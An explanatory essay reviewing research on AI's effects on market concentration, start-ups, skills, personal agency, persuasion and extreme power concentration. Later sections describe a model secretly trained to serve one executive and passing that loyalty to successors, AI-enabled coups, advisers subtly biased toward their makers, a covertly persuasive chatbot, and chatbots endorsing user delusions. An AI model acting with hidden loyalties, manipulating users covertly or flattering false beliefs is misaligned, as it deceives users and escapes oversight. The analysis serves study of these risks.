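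Mark-ups, or how far firms' prices exceed their costs, kept rising faster in industries that hired more AI staff. Customers therefore didn't necessarily get a better deal, even though the largest firms stopped gaining market share on their rivals. The measure may exaggerate the rise, because it compares sales with the direct cost of producing goods. If a company replaces factory workers with programmers and lists the programmers under a different heading in its accounts, its mark-up will seem to rise even if its profits stay the same.

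These are correlations, and the paper is labelled an incomplete draft. The data on concentration cover only listed companies, so they could miss small private firms losing customers to large listed ones. Job adverts have also become a worse guide to which firms use AI. In 2015 a firm that wanted AI usually had to hire someone to build it, but by 2025 it could buy a subscription without advertising for a specialist.

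### Why concentration might rise and then fall

Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which a firm has to pay a fixed cost before it can use AI, for example to reorganise its work and train its staff. Let $\phi$ be the firm's productivity, $\pi_a$ its profit with AI before the fixed cost, $\pi_n$ its profit without AI, and $\Omega\phi$ the fixed cost, which is higher for more productive firms. The firm adopts AI if:

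$\pi_a(\phi) - \Omega\phi > \pi_n(\phi)$

More productive firms adopt AI first because they are larger and can spread its cost over more sales. When AI gets better or cheaper, firms that already use it produce more and take customers from the rest, which raises concentration. But some smaller firms also start using it and win customers back, which lowers concentration. The first effect is stronger while few firms use AI, and the second becomes stronger as it spreads.

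Suppose a chain sells 500 loaves a day in a town where ten bakers sell 50 each, so it has half the market. The chain adopts AI and sells 20% more, while the bakers sell the same as before, and its share rises to about 55%. Then AI becomes cheap enough for the bakers, who also sell 20% more, and the chain's share falls back to 50%. The spread of AI undoes the chain's gain in market share but doesn't reduce its share below where it started.

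In the model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. About 18% of American firms used it at the start of 2026, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall as AI spreads further. At the autumn figure of 24.6%, the country would be well past the peak.

That 15% comes from the model's assumptions, not from observation. The economists chose the model's settings to match facts such as the share of firms using AI and the share of workers those firms employ. The match is imperfect, and only 15.2% of firms in the model use AI. That puts the model's American economy almost exactly at the turning point, so a small error in the settings could put the country on the other side of it. The general pattern is more robust. It still appears when firms in the model can improve their AI with their own data, which ought to favour large firms. But the model compares settled economies and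 leaves out the years of adjustment between them, when a large firm might use a temporary lead to buy its rivals.

The average mark-up may keep rising even after concentration starts to fall. This happens if AI spreads because it gets cheaper to run, since firms that already use it keep part of the saving. If AI spreads because it gets easier to install, mark-ups eventually fall too. The steady link between AI hiring and mark-ups since 2010 suggests that lower running costs have mattered more.

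The break around 2019 may have another cause. Firooz and colleagues cite work by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), who found that cheaper computing helped large companies with a lot of data, while language models, which are good at making sense of raw data, helped smaller ones. If that is right, concentration depends more on the kind of AI than on how many firms use it. A new kind that worked best with huge amounts of computing power could then raise concentration again, even if nearly every firm had it.

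Large companies seem to have gained market power more from inventing AI than from using it. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD working paper by Calligaris and colleagues, found that using older kinds of AI was not associated with a significant increase in market power. But sales were more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated, and firms that patented AI inventions tended to increase their mark-ups faster, especially in the technology sector. The paper's descriptive evidence on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, points to opportunities for small firms but also to advantages for firms that were already capable.

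### More new firms, most of them small

If AI gives a baker the skills of an accountant and a programmer, more people should be starting businesses. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, tested this in the United States. They calculated each industry's exposure to generative AI using data on the tasks people ask Anthropic's Claude to do and the occupations that involve those tasks. Software was near the top and mining near the bottom. They compared how the number of new firms changed in more and less exposed industries after the first popular AI tools appeared in late 2022.

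In a commercial database of American businesses, the number of new firms grew about 20% more in the industries highly exposed to AI. All of the extra firms were smaller than the usual new firm in their industry. In a separate sample of start-ups, mostly technology companies, those in exposed fields began with nearly 25% fewer employees. New firms also spread out geographically, and their number increased more outside California, Massachusetts and New York, where most venture capital investors are based.

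Bena and colleagues also found that employment in firms less than two years old was 7.4% higher in the exposed industries, and earnings were about 5% higher. Older firms showed no significant change. The young firms' founders had mostly left growing companies and don't seem to have taken pay cuts, which suggests that they chose to start a business and weren't pushed out of a job.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Twenty per cent more firms with 25% fewer workers each would mean about 10% fewer jobs ($1.20 \times 0.75 = 0.90$), but employment in young firms rose. The three figures come from three different sources, so they don't describe the same set of firms. Government records show a much smaller effect, with applications to register a business growing 3.8% more in exposed sectors. Those records use broad sectors, which could hide part of the effect. But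 software and similar industries also differ from mining in many other ways, and something other than AI may have affected them after 2022.

The gain in jobs is also small compared with the whole economy. If firms under two years old employ 3% of an industry's workers, a 7.4% increase in those firms' jobs adds about two jobs for every thousand workers in that industry.

*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares neighbourhoods in China instead of industries. It divides the country into more than 166,000 cells of about five square kilometres and counts the new firms registered in each between 2021 and 2024. A cell counts as strong in AI if someone there filed an AI patent in the 2010s. After the release of ChatGPT, these cells gained about five more new firms a quarter than other cells in the same city. That adds up to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms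 in China.

All of the increase came from small firms (those with registered capital below one million yuan), while the number of new large firms fell. The share of founders who had recently started another company also fell, so AI seems to have especially helped beginners. When Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with patents unrelated to AI, the effect largely disappeared, which suggests that the increase was not simply due to inventive neighbourhoods doing well. The national total would still be too high if some founders registered in an AI district instead of a neighbouring one.

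Cai and colleagues call generative AI a "pro-competitive force". They have good evidence that it helps small firms get started, but they counted new firms, not sales, so we can't tell whether those firms took business from large ones.

### Solo founders and teams

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) looks at what happens after people launch a product. It covers 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where developers present new digital products, such as apps, and users vote for the ones they like. Launches rose by 40% in the year after ChatGPT appeared. By 2025, launches by solo founders had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams, and the shift was largest in fields such as financial software, where people had usually worked in teams.

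Few of these products seem to have become lasting businesses. Even before ChatGPT, 95.1% of solo founders posted no update on the site within a year of launching, and 97% posted none afterwards. Teams' share of the site's daily top ten rose slightly, from 50% to 53%, and teams of five or more gained most. Because far more solo founders were competing for the remaining places, each solo product had a much worse chance of reaching the top ten.

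The researchers conclude that AI makes it easier to start a product but hasn't replaced the mix of knowledge and experience in a good team. They may be right, but first-day votes are a rough measure of quality, and five founders can ask more friends to vote than one can. Abandoned products aren't necessarily failures either, since someone who can test an idea in a weekend loses little by dropping it. The data also end in July 2025, before AI agents could do many of the tasks for which a solo founder still needed a partner.

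These results fit Karpathy's argument that chatbots help individuals most with things they are bad at. A programmer who couldn't design a website can now launch one alone. But this hasn't yet helped solo founders beat teams, which can use the same chatbots.

### Weaker and stronger workers

Within a single job, AI has tended to help weaker workers more. The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, the workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better, while the best workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell a little.

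The pattern was different for people running their own businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser they could message on their phones. On average, the adviser made no difference to business results, but results improved by about 15% for owners whose businesses had been doing well and fell by about 8% for those whose businesses had been doing badly. Both groups asked for advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder problems.

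One explanation is that running a shop takes more judgement than answering customers' questions. A support worker gets a suggested reply to a waiting customer and quickly finds out if it is wrong. A shop owner who gets ten ideas for increasing sales has to work out which one suits the shop, and may lose money before learning that the choice was wrong. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and a newer model might give struggling owners fewer bad ideas.

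AI seems to help stronger firms most, as it did with the Kenyan shops, whereas among the support workers it helped the less skilled most. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI, and Bonney and colleagues found that firms using it in more parts of the business tended to perform better. Either result could arise because AI improves firms or because well-run firms are better at adopting it. AI could therefore narrow performance gaps between workers in the same office while widening those between employers.

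Workers may not gain power even if AI narrows the differences in how well they perform. If a beginner with AI can do nearly as well as somebody with ten years' experience, the experienced worker becomes easier to replace and loses leverage. The beginner gets a job that might once have been out of reach, but many other beginners could do it just as well.

### Why more new firms need not mean less concentration

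Many new firms can together hold a very small share of the market. For example, a chain might have half of a city's bread sales and a hundred small bakers 0.5% each. If twenty people use AI to open bakeries and each wins 0.25% of sales, the number of firms grows by about a fifth. But if the newcomers take their customers from the hundred small bakers, the chain still has half the market and the HHI stays at about 0.25.

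Some common measures of concentration can rise when tiny firms enter. In an economy with 100,000 firms, the top 1% is the largest 1,000. If 20,000 one-person firms join, the top 1% becomes the largest 1,200, which together have a larger share of sales than the original 1,000 did, even though none of them has grown. Concentration among American corporations also rose over the past century while the number of corporations was growing.

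New firms may also depend on large ones. Bena and colleagues looked at start-ups with products built on generative AI and classified them by how much they relied on other companies' models. About 44% relied on them heavily and another 51% to a meaningful extent, while only 1.3% built their own basic models or infrastructure. When a start-up that relies on another company's model wins a customer from an established software company, part of what the customer pays goes to a supplier like OpenAI or Anthropic. That supplier could raise its prices or launch a similar product.

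So far competition has limited this power. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A start-up that can switch between suppliers doesn't depend much on any one of them, though it still needs several to choose from.

Finally, large established companies can buy the start-ups that succeed, and Calligaris and colleagues found that they frequently buy AI start-ups. The founders may become rich, which spreads wealth to people who didn't have it before, but the large company gets the product and its customers.

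### What longer data would settle

If AI-era start-ups grow as fast as earlier ones did, their larger number should eventually reduce the market share of established firms. If most stay at one or two people, they will affect their founders more than the structure of the economy. The start-ups of 2023 and 2024 are too young to show which will happen. Researchers could follow them for ten years and record how many survive, how much they sell and who acquires them.

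The model by Firooz and colleagues can also be tested over time. AI spread early in information, finance and professional services, where more than half of very large firms were using it by the start of 2026. If concentration falls once enough firms have AI, as the model predicts, it should fall in those industries before it falls in retail and manufacturing. If their leading firms keep gaining market share instead, the model is probably wrong about what happens when small firms catch up.

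Researchers would need sales figures for both private and listed companies, and a record of which firms use AI and for what. The Census Bureau could provide much of this by linking its AI survey to the payroll and sales records it already holds. It could then see whether small firms that adopt AI take customers from large firms or only from other small ones.

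## Individual agency at work and in daily life

Individual agency is how much say people have over their own lives. Market shares don't measure it, and it is difficult to measure as a whole, but researchers can study some of its parts.

To have agency, people need real options, such as another employer or bank, and the skill to act on them. They also need control over their judgement, so that their beliefs and aims are their own, and freedom from arbitrary power, so that nobody can interfere in their lives at will.

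Philosophers call this last part non-domination, or republican freedom. As Arnet explains in *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress* (2026), a slave whose master gives no orders for a year is still not free, because the master could give one tomorrow. We therefore can't measure this kind of freedom by counting how often powerful people interfere.

Arnet applies the idea to governments and companies that hold large amounts of data about people. These organisations may do no harm because they lack the power, because courts, elections and competitors restrain them, or because they choose to behave well. People protected only by that choice are in the slave's position. Iran spent about 15 years building a system of digital censorship and surveillance, then used face recognition and internet blackouts to help crush protests in a crackdown that killed at least 7,000 people. Before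 the crackdown, the government could already have used the system against Iranians who had never been troubled by it.

If freedom strictly required non-domination, almost everyone would be unfree, since any neighbour could burn down your house. The usual reply is that the law punishes arson, so the neighbour's power isn't arbitrary. But laws work better in some places than in others, so non-domination is a matter of degree.

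### Rated by software

Employers use software to set shifts, time tasks and rate staff, a practice called algorithmic management. Employers and banks also use it to screen applicants. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". The institute says more than a decade of evidence shows that these systems concentrate power in the organisations that use them, and leave the people being judged less secure and unable to contest the results.

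The claim that AI moves wealth and power from individuals to large organisations is too sweeping, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for their own purposes. It fits loan applications much better, since applicants don't choose the software that assesses them and may not know it exists.

Teachers in Houston, Texas, could lose their jobs over low scores that they were unable to contest. The school district rated them with a private company's software, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores. The company kept its formulas secret, so teachers couldn't recalculate their scores, and the district didn't check them either. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge let the case go forward because the teachers had no meaningful way to find errors. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

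In republican terms, even a teacher with an excellent score was subject to arbitrary power, because next year's score would also be calculated in secret. The harm came more from the secrecy than from the software. A head teacher with favourites can be just as arbitrary, and a program with published rules and a proper appeal might leave staff freer than before. The teachers also had a legal protection that most workers lack, because the American constitution's guarantee of due process restrains only governments. A private warehouse could give its staff the same kind of secret score without facing a due process claim.

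Shared software can also reduce people's options. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is $0.3^5$, or about one in 400. If all five use the same screening program and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 30%. Each employer rejects as many good applicants as before, but anyone the program misjudges is now rejected by all five.

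### Losing a skill or never learning it

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it in some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

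The study compared two periods, so something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. It didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. More of the later patients were men, but men are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference can't explain a fall in detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that detection of the more advanced growths did not significantly decline, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. *Brainrot* (2026) overstates the evidence when it reports that AI substantially reduced the doctors' ability. It mentions that the centres assigned examinations randomly, but they did so only after introducing the AI, so patients weren't randomly assigned to the "before" group.

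A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
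|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The inexperienced doctors' gain after the AI was removed disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, so the AI hadn't taught them anything measurable. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the result for experienced doctors is firmer. Its margin of error allows for a small loss of skill, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. The two studies used different software and counted different growths, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but together they make a large loss of skill among experienced doctors less likely.

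There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning in the first place. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, participants practised 11 fraction problems, some of them with a chatbot that already had the answers. Everyone then did three more problems alone. Those who had used the chatbot solved 71%, and the rest solved 77%. An earlier version found a much larger gap, 57% to 74%, but it excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and the chatbot may have helped weak participants avoid exclusion.

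In one experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked a chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task, though the groups had scored about the same on a test beforehand. The session lasted about 15 minutes, and participants weren't paid more for correct answers. We can't tell from this experiment what years of chatbot use do, though it is plausible that people who skip practice learn less.

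Shen and Tamkin's study of 52 novice programmers, summarised in *Brainrot*, found that those with AI understood the material less well than those without it and weren't significantly faster. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) concludes that skill loss depends on how people use AI, not just on whether they have it. It adds that AI tutors that hold back answers can prevent this loss, but nobody has yet shown that they leave people better at working alone than practice without AI would.

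### Letting a chatbot decide

People can keep all their skills and still let a chatbot do their thinking about what matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. Anthropic employed two of the four authors.

Under one definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a housing project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could falsely tell them that the forest is only scrub. It could pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't their own view. Or it could write their letter to the council and misstate their position.

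The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model graded this potential in each conversation from "none" to "severe". It rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, such as when a chatbot agreed with a user's delusion about a government plot. Severe potential for handing over moral judgements or personal decisions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At the rate for distorted beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases.

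About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in some way, compared with under 1% of those on software. In some conversations about relationships, users asked the chatbot to write their messages to a partner in full and sent them unchanged. A few came back and wrote that "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that it harmed them.

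In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, often with regret, but stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trained its models only to win users' approval could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a scoring model of the kind developers use in training, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

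The grading was fairly rough because, although over 95% of the AI's grades were within one level of a human's, there were only four levels. Some of the flagged conversations may also have helped people. For example, a friend who tells someone to leave a violent partner is making a moral judgement for them, and may be right. In the ratings data, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed or different people were leaving ratings.

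### Persuasion

A chatbot can also influence people's judgement on behalf of somebody else. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then had them discuss it by text with an AI or a human. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When people could donate from a £1 bonus, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

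The AI seems to have won because it wrote so much more, so quickly. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Being persuaded by good evidence isn't a loss of agency, but these people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

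Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers surveyed many of the same people again, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4.

People in such experiments also agree to discuss politics with a chatbot, which they rarely do in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a \$1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too small a change to distinguish from zero, though a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. Another group had a normal chatbot and then one openly persuasive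 conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few openings to raise basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations; 40% of users never saw it happen. But this doesn't fully explain its weak effect. Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many conversations in which it raised basic income as those with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a real argument.

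The gap between 1 point and 21 is partly due to timing, because Velez and colleagues measured the 21 points straight after the conversation. If that effect faded as quickly as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, only about 3 points would remain after ten months. The covert chatbot was deliberately restrained, though, and a company could train a more persuasive model instead of only changing its instructions. Even so, users found the restrained chatbot more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

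Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could favour whoever can afford the most of it, but could also help a small charity compete with a rich one. If both sides in a campaign use the same model, its maker may gain power by deciding which positions the model will argue for. An AI company also has some power over users' opinions even if it never uses that power. Republican political theorists worry about unused power of this kind because someone with a kind master is still subject to the master's will. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests two restraints on the company's power. Customers may leave, and outsiders can regularly ask a chatbot the same questions to see whether its answers have become more political.

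### What people can newly do

AI also gives people abilities they didn't have. A blind person can photograph a letter, have a chatbot read it aloud, and ask which part needs an answer, without showing private business to a neighbour. A deaf person can follow a meeting through automatic captions. Like cheap legal advice, these tools give people more real options, especially those who had few before.

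AI can also help people contest decisions. If an office refuses someone a disability benefit in a six-page letter, a chatbot can explain the rule, list the evidence the office ignored and draft an appeal in an hour. This help is useful only if somebody has to read the appeal and can reverse the decision. The Houston teachers needed a right to see the formula behind their scores, which even excellent AI advisers could not have given them.

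In a large two-year experiment, Oreopoulos and Low (2026, *One Click Away*) studied an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The tutor coached pupils through mathematics problems instead of giving answers. Pupils with access gained 1.3 national percentile ranks a term, enough for a middle-ranked pupil to overtake about one in every 77 pupils nationally. Practice on the same website without AI produces similar gains.

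One explanation is that pupils seldom used the tutor. Almost all of them tried it, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of sessions in which they made a mistake. Many messages were bare answers. So most of these pupils didn't become dependent on AI, but they didn't get much out of it either. An adult who really wants to learn something might gain far more.

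### When reliance is a loss

People have always relied on things they couldn't make or do themselves. A baker buys flour without knowing how to run a mill, and nobody thinks this makes the baker less free. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. These people have lost a skill but still decide where to go.

The same goes for a doctor whose skill fades, provided that the AI is there when it matters. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Suppose AI adds those eight percentage points when it is on, and habitual use takes away the six points from the Polish study when it is off. If $p$ is the share of examinations with AI, the average change in detection is:

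$8p - 6(1 - p)$

This is positive when $p$ is above about 43%, so patients gain if the AI is on for more than that share of examinations. The calculation favours AI, because Zhou's own hospital found no benefit from a similar system, but it also favours the deskilling theory, because the Norwegian doctors lost no measurable skill. Still, it shows why a fall in unaided skill doesn't always harm the people who depend on that skill.

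Relying on a tool is more worrying when people can't tell whether it is working. The baker notices bad flour when the bread fails to rise, but somebody who never learned to program may not notice a security flaw in AI-written code, and the readers in the persuasion experiments mostly missed false claims. Checking is often the skill worth keeping, and it may take much less practice than doing the whole job. A few examinations a week without AI might be enough to keep a doctor alert, though neither colonoscopy study tested this.

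Some decisions are also poorly suited to delegation, because people often work out what they want while choosing. Asking for advice can help them do that, as it does with a good friend or doctor, and so can letting someone else choose for a while. Sharma and colleagues count deference as a loss only when people end up with beliefs or lives they wouldn't endorse if they saw them clearly.

An individual's agency also depends on who can take the tool away. A miller has little power over a baker who can buy from another mill. A blind person who runs a household through a single company's AI may gain skill and options but lose some freedom from arbitrary power, because the company can change the price or close the account. Governments can also cut off access, as the American government did when it suspended access to a leading model in the summer of 2026. A second supplier, or a model that runs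 on the person's own computer, would let them keep the new skill and options while losing much less of that freedom.

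## When concentrated power becomes a catastrophe

Someone whose AI supplier closes their account can usually switch to another. But if a few people controlled the economy, the police and the army together, everyone else would have no alternative, and they might never again be able to choose who was in charge.

Inequality and monopoly are much older than AI. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the three richest men in the world are together worth around \$1 trillion, and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, so power could become far more concentrated than it is now.

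*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets three conditions for an extreme case. AI has to help one actor or a small group acquire power, they have to use it to severely disempower most people, and the new order has to become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A chain that sells 95% of a city's bread falls far short of this, because its customers can still vote, sue it or bake at home. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, which was a catastrophe, but they ruled one country for less than four years before Vietnam's army drove them out. AI might allow a similarly unrestrained regime to rule far more people, with no foreign army able to remove it.

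### From automation to political control

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the article for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on their careers. She begins with automation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Whoever directs that many people has to convince them that the work is at least acceptable, but an AI workforce that did whatever its owner wanted would not need convincing.

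AI could also make money more powerful. A billionaire who wants ten thousand more engineers has to find them, give them work they are willing to do, and keep the growing organisation manageable. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that these limits don't apply to AI, because its owner can make more copies "at the flick of a button". She accepts, though, that computing power could run short. The people with the most money and the best models would then gain the most.

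That still doesn't put anyone in control of a government, but Hadshar describes three ways someone could gain that control. One is to seize power. Suppose the head of an AI company secretly trains a model to serve their own interests. The model helps build its successor and makes it loyal to the same person, and eventually the army buys a later model with that loyalty. A president could seize power more openly by insisting that military AI obey the president personally instead of the law.

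The second way is economic. A government could come to rely on a few AI companies for its revenue, as oil states rely on oil, and cater to them instead of its voters. Or one company or country could outgrow everyone else. Suppose a company produces 1% of the world's output and doubles its production every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After $n$ years, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is:

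$\frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{2}{1.03}\right)^n$

The company would reach 99% of world output in about 14 years, or about 60 if it grew by 20% a year instead. Both estimates hold only if rivals never copy its methods and no government taxes it heavily or breaks it up, which is a lot to assume even over 14 years. Hadshar calls all these economic routes quite speculative.

Most people would lose from any of this, so they would have good reason to stop it if they saw it coming. The third way is therefore to damage public understanding. AI companies might work in secret, events might move too fast to follow, and people might rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. Hadshar says researchers have studied this least. Experiments on persuasion so far give mixed support for this third way, because AI was very persuasive but its effects mostly faded.

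Each of these makes the others easier, as Hadshar illustrates with an invented company called Apex AI. In 2029 its AI becomes as good at AI research as human scientists. The American government fears China, so it puts all the country's AI development under a council and gives Apex three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 most federal tax revenue comes from AI companies. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the compute behind American AI, but the council's models predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear that the merger is in the national interest. By 2035 the executives could take over by force, but they already have enough influence that they don't need to.

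Elections might well continue. In the interview, Hadshar imagines political parties choosing their candidates with the help of biased AI systems, while voters without jobs pick whoever offers the best handouts. In this scenario, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and the handouts are a more generous version of the bribe Mumford described.

The scenario is internally consistent, but that doesn't make it likely. One company would have to gain a large lead, a government would have to hand over a third of its most important committee, and the hidden bias would have to go unnoticed for years. Hadshar also says that if AI had stopped improving when she spoke, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range. Her argument therefore depends mostly on forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built.

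### When nobody can refuse

The fear of permanent rule comes mainly from the possibility that AI could replace the people a ruler depends on. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that AI systems loyal to one person would remove that constraint.

Suppose a plot to overthrow a government needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing or warning somebody. The chance that nobody refuses or gives a warning is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. If AI cuts the number of people needed to 20, the chance rises to 82%.

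Real soldiers don't decide independently. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, because the rest of the army thought the plotters had already won and stayed in its barracks. Human armies are therefore a weaker safeguard than the calculation suggests, and plotters might not need a fully automated army, only a few obedient units and enough control over the news.

Keeping power is a different problem from taking it. Rulers have fallen because their generals or ministers turned on them, their subjects went on strike or rebelled, or another country defeated them, and those who avoided all this eventually died. AI could weaken each of these limits. Loyal AI systems could replace the generals and ministers, and strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did the work and the fighting. A state that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. After a dictator's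 death, AI systems could go on governing by the dictator's values.

A regime would have to escape nearly all of these dangers to last. If its chance of falling in any year is $h$, its chance of lasting $n$ years is:

$(1-h)^n$

A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has only a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% raises that chance to 90%, but the regime still has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. So making a regime much safer from revolt doesn't make it permanent, and a quarrel among the rulers' heirs or a fault in the AI could still bring it down. Even so, a regime that lasted 300 years would be bad enough for the people who lived under it.

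Permanence matters most because people can eventually correct most other political mistakes. Hadshar asks what would have happened if the Romans or the Victorians had made their moral blind spots permanent policy. Roman slavery might never have ended. Even well-meaning rulers today probably have blind spots too, and nobody could overrule them if their power were permanent.

### Presidents and chief executives

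In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The article also tries to estimate who would be in charge.

That figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century, and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it does, would get an overall probability of about 9% ($0.23 \times 0.8 \times 0.5$). The 23% doesn't cover the other cases, in which a few people might still take control.

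The estimates have wide ranges and combine the writer's gut feelings with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Dividing a question into parts helps readers see where they disagree, but it doesn't add evidence, and small errors in the parts can add up. If a takeover needs five things to happen, each with a 75% chance once the previous ones have happened, the total chance is 24%. If each chance is actually 65%, the total falls to 12%, and if each is 85%, it rises to 44%. The estimates are best read as one informed person's opinion, with reasoning clear enough for readers to challenge.

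Presidents, prime ministers and dictators play a part in over half of the estimated risk. The two routes that contribute most are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI, and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes led only by company leaders add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. The estimate for these routes is lower mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and stop it.

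If this is right, governments are a greater danger than large firms. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and this may matter more because a president would need to win over or take control of only five companies than because one of them could defeat the state. A head of government also has uses for AI that a company doesn't. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes how political leaders, elected or not, could use better surveillance and law enforcement to subdue the opposition. The argument that AI moves power from individuals to large organisations would still hold, since it covers states as well as firms. But information about whose orders the army's AI systems follow would give better early warning than shares of the AI market.

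The limit of 25 people also excludes rule by a party of a thousand, although most people would be little better off if a thousand rulers ignored them than if 20 did. It excludes gradual disempowerment too, in which people lose influence even though nobody seizes power.

### What 272 experts thought

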